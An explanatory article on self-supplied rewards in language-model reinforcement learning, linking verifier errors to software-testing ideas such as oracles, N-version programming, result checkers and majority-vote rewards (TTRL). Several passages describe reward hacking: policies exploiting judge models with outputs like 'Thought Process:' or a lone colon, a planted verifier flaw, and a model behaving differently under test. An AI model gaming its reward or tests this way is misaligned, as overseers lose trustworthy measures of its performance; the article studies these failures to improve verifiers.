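# Self-supplied rewards in reinforcement learning: when the verifier is part of the system under test

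## What a test oracle is, and what changes when a model supplies its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write responses, scoring each one, and making the high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from a check outside the model, such as an answer key or a set of tests that run the code. Some setups instead take the score from a model inside the training loop, using its most frequent answer, its confidence, its judgment of its own work, or its network's activations. This is a self-supplied reward, often called an "intrinsic reward" in papers, and it is not based on an independent correct answer.

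Self-supplied rewards are attractive mostly because they reduce the cost of labelling. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that human labels are expensive, and that reliable ones become hard to get at all once models match or pass the experts who would write them. The drawback is that a wrong answer can earn full reward, and nothing in the training loop will reveal the error. Software engineers faced the same problem with ordinary programs decades earlier, and their vocabulary fits the new case well.

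### Programs with no answer key

To test a program is to run it on some input and decide whether the output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the system under test as the program being tested and the test oracle as the procedure that separates its correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. An oracle can be a formal specification, an older version of the program, or a person looking at the screen.

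Often no good oracle exists. Elaine Weyuker described this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, in 1982. Her "non-testable" programs are the ones people write because they don't already know the answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester can easily confirm that the path it returns exists, but confirming that no shorter one exists is about as hard as the original problem.

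An imperfect oracle can pass a wrong output, which is a false accept, or fail a correct one, which is a false reject. Barr and colleagues measure both against an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle with no false accepts is sound, one with no false rejects is complete, and in general no oracle is both. Most papers instead use "false positive" and "false negative", which can have opposite meanings in software testing and reinforcement learning. In *GenMorph* (2023), a software-testing paper, a false positive is a correct run that the oracle fails. In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers in reinforcement learning, it is a wrong response that earns reward.

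A tester without an oracle can have the program written twice. Davis and Weyuker called the second version a pseudo-oracle. A different team, perhaps using a different programming language, writes its own program for the same task, and the tester looks for inputs on which the two programs' outputs differ. Fault-tolerant systems extend the idea by running many versions and choosing the output by vote during operation. Both methods depend on the versions being independent. If two programs contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, and separately written programs do sometimes fail on the same inputs.

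Chen and colleagues proposed a method that needs only one program. The tester checks a metamorphic relation, which is a relation that must hold between the program's outputs for related inputs, and doesn't need to know any correct output. The standard example is a program that computes sine. Since sin(0.7) equals sin(π − 0.7), the tester runs the program on both 0.7 and π − 0.7 and compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug.

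Agreement proves much less, because metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026, *Gimitest*). A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both sin(π − x) = sin x and sin(−x) = −sin x. A third relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, catches it, because 0 + 0 is not 1. But a program that computes sin(3x) by mistake satisfies all three.

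Relations find real bugs. Chen and colleagues describe a search program that skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of a sorted list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the target 25, it correctly returns position 6, so the original test passes. That result implies that 18 should be at position 5 and 40 at position 7, and searching for either neighbour exposes the fault.

In the terms of Barr and colleagues, a valid relation gives an oracle that is complete, meaning it never rejects correct behavior, but usually unsound, meaning it accepts some incorrect behavior. *GenMorph*, a tool that searches for relations automatically, is designed to eliminate false rejects first and then minimize false accepts. That order suits testers, who lose time on every false alarm, but a reward should put avoiding false accepts first, because training searches for whatever the oracle accepts,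 whether or not it is correct.

With language models, even comparing outputs is less exact. Two paraphrases of a question should get the same answer, but the test needs a way to judge whether two differently worded answers are equivalent. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, acknowledges that the model-based similarity score in one such test suite "effectively becomes part of the oracle".

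### How a reward changes a model

In ordinary testing, an oracle's verdict goes into a report, but in reinforcement learning it changes the system under test. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a question x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). The verifier is the oracle whose verdict becomes the reward. If the verdict comes from an independent correct answer or an exact check, the reward is called a gold reward.

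A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular. The policy writes a group of responses to the same question, and the verifier gives the i-th response a reward rᵢ, in the simplest case 1 or 0. Each response then gets an advantage, which compares it with its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If 2 of 8 responses pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If all eight pass, or none does, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Some variants subtract the mean but don't divide by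 the standard deviation.

This formula doesn't include correctness, so if one of the two accepted responses is wrong, it still gets the same +1.73 as the other. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false accepts.

Many setups also charge the policy for drifting away from where it started. They maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually a copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the price of drifting. For a single question this problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Add a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero.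 This gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant, and so

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, then divided by a constant so that the probabilities sum to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, the factor is exp(1/β) for accepted responses and 1 for rejected ones. All accepted responses get the same factor, so if one was five times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives the general version, in which responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy.

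As β shrinks, the factor for accepted responses grows without limit, and the probability of rejected responses falls toward zero. The result approaches the starting model restricted to the responses that the verifier accepts. A long enough training run can approach the same limit without a tiny β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training, each using the previous round's result as its reference, have the same optimum as one round with β/k.

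### A worked example

Take a question on which a model is right 20% of the time, and a verifier that accepts 95% of its correct responses and 10% of its wrong ones. The verdict is fixed, meaning that the same response always gets the same verdict. Accepted correct responses make up 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 of everything the model writes, and accepted wrong ones make up 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. The average reward therefore starts at 0.27. Optimization multiplies both parts by the same factor, so when only accepted responses remain, the reward is 1 and the accuracy is 0.19/0.27, or about 0.70. The formula also gives the steps in between:

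| Drift penalty β | Average reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Towards 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Training more than tripled the model's accuracy here. But the reward overstates accuracy by 7 points at the start and by 30 at the end, and anyone who saw only the reward would think the question was solved. A rise in measured reward without a matching rise in real success is called proxy exploitation, or reward hacking. More training with the same verifier will not help, because every response now passes and every advantage is therefore zero.

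The ceiling of 0.70 is the share of accepted responses that were correct before training began, and it depends heavily on how hard the question is. With the same verifier, a model that starts out right half the time ends at 0.90, and one that starts out right 5% of the time ends at 0.33. Unfortunately, self-supplied rewards are most tempting where answer keys are missing, and those questions tend to be hard, so the ceiling there tends to be low.

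False accepts also matter more than false rejects. Halving the false accepts, from 10% to 5%, raises the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.83, while eliminating false rejects raises it only to 0.71. A verifier with no false accepts would bring accuracy to 1 even if it rejected most correct responses, as long as it accepted some.

The effect of verifier errors depends heavily on whether the verdict on each response is fixed. Suppose the verifier has the same error rates but errs at random, independently each time it scores a response. Every correct response then earns 0.95 on average and every wrong one earns 0.10, so no wrong response is reliably rewarded, and full optimization raises accuracy to 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case with Youden's index J, which is 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate, or 0.85 in this example. While J is above zero, the updates still push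 toward correct answers, but more slowly. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which injected errors into rewards from unit tests, are consistent with this analysis. With 5% false rejects, raising false accepts from 5% to 15% did not lower the best test score, which was 0.89 at 5% and 0.91 at 15%, though this result comes from a single random seed.

Systematic errors in a verifier can make training fail. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which researchers planted one flaw in the verifier, so that it rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". The policy's final success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts how such errors will affect training.

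A collapse like that can also go well below the worked example's ceiling of 0.70, which assumes an ideal optimizer and a fixed verdict. The exact optimum preserves proportions among accepted responses, but a real policy is a network trained in small steps, and He and colleagues point out that each step covers only part of the distance to the optimum. During training, a trick that works on every question is probably easier to learn than the correct method for each.

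### Three ways a verifier can be inside the system

All of this applies to any faulty verifier, including an answer key with misprints. When a model supplies its own reward, the errors come from a different source and may change during training. The verifier can be part of the system under test in three ways, and each invalidates a different part of the worked example.

A verifier that is the same model as the policy, or was trained on similar data, tends to be wrong about the same questions and to accept the mistakes the policy makes most often. It is a pseudo-oracle that lacks independence. The 10% in the example would be higher from the start, and the ceiling would be lower. Using several different models helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models, working as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

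A judge model reads the response it grades, so the policy writes part of the judge's input and may sway the verdict. Some judges will approve a response containing only a colon. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to pass responses that opened like reasoning. A judge from an unrelated model family can also have this weakness. The 10% is misleading here even if measured carefully, because it describes the responses the model wrote before training rewarded it for writing different ones.

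The verifier's weights may also change with the policy. A frozen verifier keeps the same weights throughout training, while a live verifier is the policy itself or learns alongside it. With a live verifier, the same response can fail at one step and pass a hundred steps later. The set of accepted responses is no longer fixed, so 0.70 is no longer a prediction of anything. He et al.'s central objections to rewards from the model's own state include that these rewards shift with the model's distribution and can amplify arbitrary patterns.

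Freezing the verifier's weights deals only with that last problem. The verifier still has to judge new kinds of output. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement from outside reinforcement learning in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses from weak models and 17% from strong ones.

Shared errors, a verifier that changes with the policy, and susceptibility to persuasive wording are separate problems with different remedies. A majority vote among the policy's own samples shares the policy's errors and changes with its weights, but persuasive wording doesn't affect it because it counts only final answers. A frozen judge from another developer doesn't change during training and makes partly different errors, but it may still wrongly reward the colon. A policy that grades its own work with its current weights is vulnerable to all three problems.

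### Intrinsic and external rewards

He et al. divide rewards that need no human labels by their source. Intrinsic rewards come from the model alone, based on either its certainty about a response or the agreement among an ensemble of its samples. External rewards come from outside the model. Some use unlabeled text, where the model has to predict how a real document continues. Others use tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, where a compiler, a proof assistant or the rules of a puzzle can determine whether an answer is correct. He et al. think external rewards are more promising in the long term because a compiler, for example, does not become less reliable as the model improves.

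That seems right for compilers, but the argument is shakier for self-verification, which is also in the external group. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a model combines given numbers to reach a target, and the same model then judges, under a separate prompt, whether its expression works. Checking is easy on this task, but the verdict still comes from the model's own weights, so the verifier is inside the system, unlike a compiler. The results were still encouraging. True success kept rising, even though the policy exploited the verifier around step 200 and the reward's agreement with the truth temporarily fell. How far this carries over to tasks that are harder to check is an open question.

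The same problem arises in safety testing when one model learns to attack another and earns reward when an attack appears to succeed. The evidence of success often comes from the model under attack. A false accept here is an attack that scores as a success without working, and training will reinforce it just as it reinforces a wrong answer that passes.

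## Programs checked by other programs or by themselves

Engineers can check a program without an answer key by taking a vote among several versions of it, or by comparing its output with its own outputs on related inputs. Both methods closely resemble self-supplied rewards. Voting relies on the versions failing independently, and an experiment in the 1980s found that they don't. Self-comparison has been proven to work for some mathematical functions, and the conditions of that proof are a useful standard for judging a model that supplies its own reward.

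### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The voting method in fault-tolerant systems is called N-version programming, where N is the number of separately written versions. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways also had two such programs in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

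Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two earlier experiments that used a second version of a program as a pseudo-oracle and counted an output as correct whenever the two versions agreed. They designed their own experiment to look for the errors that this comparison misses.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, and a single wrong result counted as a failure. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran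 the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight versions failed on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 inputs would be expected to have multiple failures. The observed count is about 100 standard deviations higher, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

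Versions written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so habits shared by students at one university do not fully explain the common failures. One Virginia version failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one California version failed on all 323. The California version failed on only 936 inputs in total, so chance alone would produce less than one shared failure on average.

Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to specific mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases because the computer rounds. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson believed that none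 of these shared faults came from an unclear specification, and that some parts of the problem were just easy to get wrong.

### The dispute over the experiment

The paper drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

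In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson argued that poor workmanship was an unlikely explanation, because their versions had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. They also objected to counting only identical faults, because a vote goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. The UCLA specification had 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, so its programmers had less freedom to write different programs than Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

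A replication is stronger evidence than any of these arguments. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) reports an experiment in which a group led by NASA ran 20 versions of a program on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the group used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The replication wasn't fully independent, since Knight was a co-author, but John Kelly, one of the critics, was a co-author too.

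Some of the criticism still stands. The programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other applications. Another critic, Mark Joseph, pointed out that when two of three versions fail in different ways, no wrong answer gets a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. That is the right standard for a flight computer, but for a reward, the difference between no answer and a wrong one matters, because a wrong answer wins a vote only if enough versions agree on it.

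Voting did improve reliability. Out of a million inputs, the average single version failed on about 700 and the average three-version majority on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

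### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

It is tempting to blame shared failures on shared textbooks or secret conversations. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that neither is necessary. Imagine all the versions that programmers might write for a given specification, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. Now pick two versions at random. On that particular input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

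P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Assuming independence means dropping the variance term, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So whenever difficulty varies, versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicated. Littlewood and colleagues explain that seeing one version fail suggests the input is hard, which makes the next version more likely to fail too.

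Three versions produce a wrong majority when at least two fail. On an input with failure probability θ, that has probability

3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³ = 3θ² − 2θ³

Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, each version fails independently on these with probability 0.5, and no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of inputs. For three versions, the formula gives a failure rate of 3(0.25) − 2(0.125) = 0.5 on the hard inputs, so the vote also fails on 5% of all inputs, and adding more versions doesn't change this. Putting the overall rate of 0.05 into the formula, as if failures were independent across all inputs, would wrongly predict a three-version failure rate of about 0.7%.

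Small changes in the difficulty of the hard inputs matter a lot. The table shows this for the case where a tenth of inputs are hard and nothing fails on the others.

| Failure probability on a hard input | One version | Three versions | Five versions | Very many versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 10% |

Adding more versions to the vote reduces failures on inputs that most versions get right, but makes failure nearly certain on inputs that most get wrong. A real program has inputs of both kinds, so the failure rate can be lowest at an intermediate number of versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, it is lowest with seven versions and then rises. Even in a favourable example with no inputs that most versions get wrong, they needed 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared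 with five under the formula that assumes versions fail independently.

The model describes a language model's samples even better than it describes programmers, because separately sampled answers to the same question from a language model with fixed weights are independent given the question. Their errors still cluster, because some questions are harder for that language model than others. Drawing more samples measures the language model's preferred answer more precisely but provides no new evidence about whether that answer is right.

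Versions of a program written by different methods can fail together less often than versions written by different people using the same method. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions written by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty across inputs. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two patterns, which can be negative. If versions written by method A fail half the time on one tenth of inputs and nowhere else, and versions written by method B do the same on a different tenth, they never fail together, although independence would predict joint failures on 0.25% of inputs.

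Showing that a real pair of methods behaves this way is much harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. The question has become practical again because language models write code cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many programs generated from one specification. Using a single model to write them all removes most of the cost of N-version programming, but the programs will probably still share mistakes.

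### Checking one answer at a time

A vote compares one opinion with others of the same kind. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan took a different approach in the late 1980s with the result checker, a small program that tests a single output of a larger one. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f. The checker receives an input x, can run P on any inputs it needs, and uses random numbers. It must satisfy two conditions:

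- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability, whatever P does on other inputs.

An accepted output is therefore probably right, but the program may still be wrong on other inputs. If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the definition allows the checker to give either verdict.

The best-known example, a fast way to check a matrix product, predates the definition. Rūsiņš Freivalds found it in the late 1970s. Given three n × n matrices A, B and C, the task is to check the claim that AB = C. Recomputing AB by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check picks a random vector r, with each entry equally likely to be 0 or 1, computes Br, then A(Br), and compares that with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, which for n = 1,000 is 3 million instead of a billion.

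If C is correct, the two sides always match in exact arithmetic, so the check never rejects a correct product. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say D_ij. Row i of Dr is D_ij times r_j, plus terms that don't involve r_j. Whatever the other entries of r are, this sum can be zero for at most one of the two possible values of r_j, so the check catches the error at least half the time. Repeating it with 20 fresh random vectors leaves less than one chance in a million of accepting a wrong product.

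In a 2 × 2 example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the check gets A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), and rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the check misses the error, which is in the column this r leaves out. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

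The proof works only if r is chosen without regard to the errors in C, and the easiest way to ensure this is to draw r after C is fixed. If r were known in advance to be (1, 0), a program could put anything in the second column and still pass. In training, too, drawing a fresh random vector for each check makes the false accepts random, so a wrong product earns full reward at most half the time on average, while a correct one always does. Reusing a single vector throughout training would make the false accepts systematic, and a policy could learn to make all its mistakes in the columns where that vector has a zero.

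### Correcting a program with its own outputs

Result checkers can reject a wrong answer but don't supply the right one. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some functions a mostly correct program can correct itself. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) explains their method, which is simplest for linear functions, where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Take f(x) = 7x, with all arithmetic modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count. Suppose a program P has a bug at x = 13 and returns 50 instead of 91. Running it again gives 50 again. A self-corrector instead picks a random number r and computes

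P(x + r) − P(r)

With r = 40, P(53) − P(40) = 71 − 80 = −9, which is 91 modulo 100. The bug at 13 has no effect here because the corrector doesn't run the program on 13. The corrector repeats the calculation with new values of r and returns the most common answer.

This works when an ordinary vote doesn't because each call gets a random input, however hard x itself may be. For a fixed x, r is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, and so is x + r. If P is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, then P(r) and P(x + r) are each wrong with probability ε. The trial can fail only if at least one of the two calls is wrong, so it fails with probability at most 2ε. This bound holds even though the calls aren't independent, since r determines x + r.

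In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the random shift caps the difficulty of every input at 2ε. If ε is below a quarter, each trial is right more than half the time on every input, and a majority vote among enough trials is almost certain to be right. With ε = 5%, a single trial fails at most 10% of the time. A majority vote fails at most 2.8% of the time with three trials and at most about 0.03% with eleven. The versions in the earlier example also failed on 5% of inputs, but voting didn't help them because their errors were concentrated on the hard inputs.

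The same idea works for other functions, including multiplication. To compute x times y, the corrector splits each number into two random parts and adds the four products of those parts. Each trial now calls the program four times, so the program has to be more accurate. If it is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, all four calls are right at least three quarters of the time.

### Consistent and wrong

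Self-correction requires a program that is right on most inputs, which has yet to be established. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-tester is meant to establish this without known correct outputs. It picks random x and y and checks the metamorphic relation P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). A theorem guarantees that a program that passes nearly all of these tests agrees with some linear function on nearly all inputs.

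A program that passes the linearity test may still compute the wrong linear function. If P computes 8x instead of 7x modulo 100, it passes every test, but its answer is wrong for every input except 0. Self-correction doesn't help, because P(x + r) − P(r) equals 8x for every r, so every trial gives the same result. All 100 linear functions on the numbers modulo 100 pass the test. For functions that take n bits and return one bit, *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016) proves that the linear ones are exactly those that add up a fixed selection of the bits, modulo 2. With 20 bits there are about a million such functions, and all of them pass.

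The tester therefore needs one fact from outside the program, in this case that f(1) = 7. Warmbrand's guide uses it in a "neighbour test", which picks a random z and checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7. Because z is random, the test applies this fact across the whole range of inputs. The program that computes 8x fails this test every time. Checking only that P(1) = 7 would be much weaker, because a program that returned 7 for that input and 8x for all others would pass, and would also pass about 97% of the linearity tests.

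Some relations already include an outside fact, as in the test for ordinary multiplication, which therefore needs no separate anchor. When that test adds two random n-bit numbers and the sum is too large for n bits, it accounts for the overflow with a term of y · 2ⁿ, which it computes without using the program. If a program returned twice the correct product, its outputs would differ by double that term, so it would fail whenever there was an overflow.

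All of this requires many runs of the program. Warmbrand's tester for multiplication modulo R passes programs that are wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and fails programs that are wrong on at least 1 in 16. Neither result is guaranteed for programs with error rates in between. At 99% confidence, the tester needs about 6,900 linearity tests and 190 neighbour tests. After that, correcting one answer at the same confidence takes about 55 trials.

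### What the guarantees depend on

These methods require someone to know in advance a relation that holds exactly for the correct function. Matrix products and linear functions have such relations, but most questions people ask a language model don't. An approximate relation gives no comparable proof.

The random shift is probably the hardest part to reproduce with a learned verifier. Adding r turns a hard input into two ordinary ones, but a paraphrase of a hard question is usually still hard. A model that has misunderstood the idea behind the question will tend to give the same wrong answer in every wording, so a vote over paraphrases is closer to Knight and Leveson's 27 programs than to self-correction. The model needs to be right more than half the time on the transformed versions of the questions it finds hardest, and a low average error rate doesn't guarantee that.

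The program also has to be accurate enough before correction starts. For linear functions, it must be wrong on fewer than a quarter of inputs, which rules out questions that a model answers correctly only 20% of the time. The program must also stay the same after testing, because the corrector relies on an error rate that the tester measures only once. A live verifier doesn't meet this condition. A program that could detect a test and behave differently during it would invalidate the measurement.

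Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also require the tester to do something different from computing f. They enforce this by requiring it to run faster than any correct program for f, not counting the time taken by its calls to P. A tester that recomputed f could contain the same bug as P. A model that grades an answer by solving the problem again has this weakness, even under a different prompt.

Even with every other check in place, an outside fact is still needed. For a linear function modulo 100, one known value is enough, because linearity relates every other output to it. When questions are unrelated, a correct answer to one is almost no evidence that the next answer is correct. A hidden anchor (an independent correctness check kept out of training and used only for auditing) then has to rely on sampling, which can require many tests. Littlewood and colleagues estimate that it takes about 4,600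 representative tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails at most once in 1,000 uses.

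## Majority vote as reward: what happens to a single question

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on test questions without using their answers, by rewarding agreement among the model's own responses. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *TTRL*, and much of the later work on majority-vote rewards extends or tries to repair it. TTRL raised test scores a lot, even though the votes share the model's mistakes.

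For each question, one round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the label.
3. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 responses, and the next round draws new samples from the updated model.

With TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average accuracy across AIME 2024, two other mathematics sets and a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, though its accuracy on the science questions fell slightly. On MATH-500, one of the mathematics sets, TTRL did nearly as well as training on the same questions with the correct answers.

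Some of this gain may have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, a smaller model improved from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model probably lost many points by rambling or by not stating its answer properly. On the hardest questions, the same model improved only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

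### Accurate rewards from wrong labels

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of them on average. Even when the majority answer was wrong, therefore, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly earned 0.

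The 92% is limited reassurance because whenever the label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, however accurate the rewards are on average. Suppose that 10 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 5 give the correct answer, and the other 49 give wrong answers that rarely repeat. The 49 correctly earn 0, so 77% of the rewards are accurate. But GRPO gives the 10 responses with the popular wrong answer an advantage of +2.32 and all the others, including the 5 correct ones, −0.43.

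A model can also earn full reward without solving anything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that if a model answered "0" to every mathematics problem, its answers would always match the majority vote.

### How the majority answer grows

He and colleagues derive the effect of this reward on a single question. Let p be the total probability of all responses that give the majority answer. With a drift penalty of β, full optimization multiplies p by the usual factor of exp(1/β) before rescaling, so the new share is

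p′ = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

and dividing by 1 − p′ gives a simpler rule for the odds:

p′ / (1 − p′) = exp(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

With β = 1, each round multiplies the majority answer's odds by about 2.72. A majority answer with a share of 0.40 has odds of 0.67, which rise to 1.81 after one round and 4.93 after two. The table shows these rounds for a question on which the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer starts close behind.

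| Rounds of full optimization | Majority answer (wrong) | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

After two rounds, about half of all groups of eight responses contain no correct answer, so even a perfect verifier would often have nothing to reward.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 even when each update stops short of the optimum. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that each update covers at least some minimum fraction s of the distance to the optimum. The policy then approaches the starting model restricted to responses that give the initial majority answer.

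Convergence is geometric. Once the share is close to 1, each update multiplies the remaining probability by at most 1 − s(1 − exp(−1/β)). If every update reached the optimum (s = 1), that factor would be exp(−1/β), or 0.37 for β = 1. If each update covers a tenth of the distance (s = 0.1), the factor is 0.94 for the same β, and halving the remaining probability takes about 11 updates.

A majority vote accepts only one answer to each question, so under the theorem's assumptions, accuracy on each question ends at either 1 or 0. The faulty verifier in the earlier example instead left accuracy at 0.70. With majority vote, final average accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the starting model's majority answer was correct.

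Zuo and colleagues report that on AMC, another set of competition problems, TTRL raised a model's average accuracy to more than 20 points above the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. Some majorities must have changed from wrong to right, which the theorem assumes can't happen. Updates on other questions can change a majority, and so can chance.

He and colleagues tested the assumption on four questions with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer's share started between 7% and 15% and rose to about 99% within 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed. But a vote among 1,024 samples has very little sampling noise, and their ordinary runs used 8. In the example above, if the other answers are all different, the runner-up gets more votes than the leader in about 29% of groups of eight and ties with it in another 16%. Even with 64 samples, the runner-up gets more votes about 15%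 of the time.

### Accuracy rises and then falls

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with gold rewards. For a while, the majority-vote run matched or beat the gold-reward run on three competition sets. Then its accuracy fell while its measured reward kept rising, a clear case of proxy exploitation. Tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of samples changed when the decline began but almost never prevented it. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

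They also trained the model on 25 questions, one per run. These runs used a reward for confidence instead of a majority vote, but their theory predicts the same sharpening for both. The model's answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model just became surer of the answer it already preferred.

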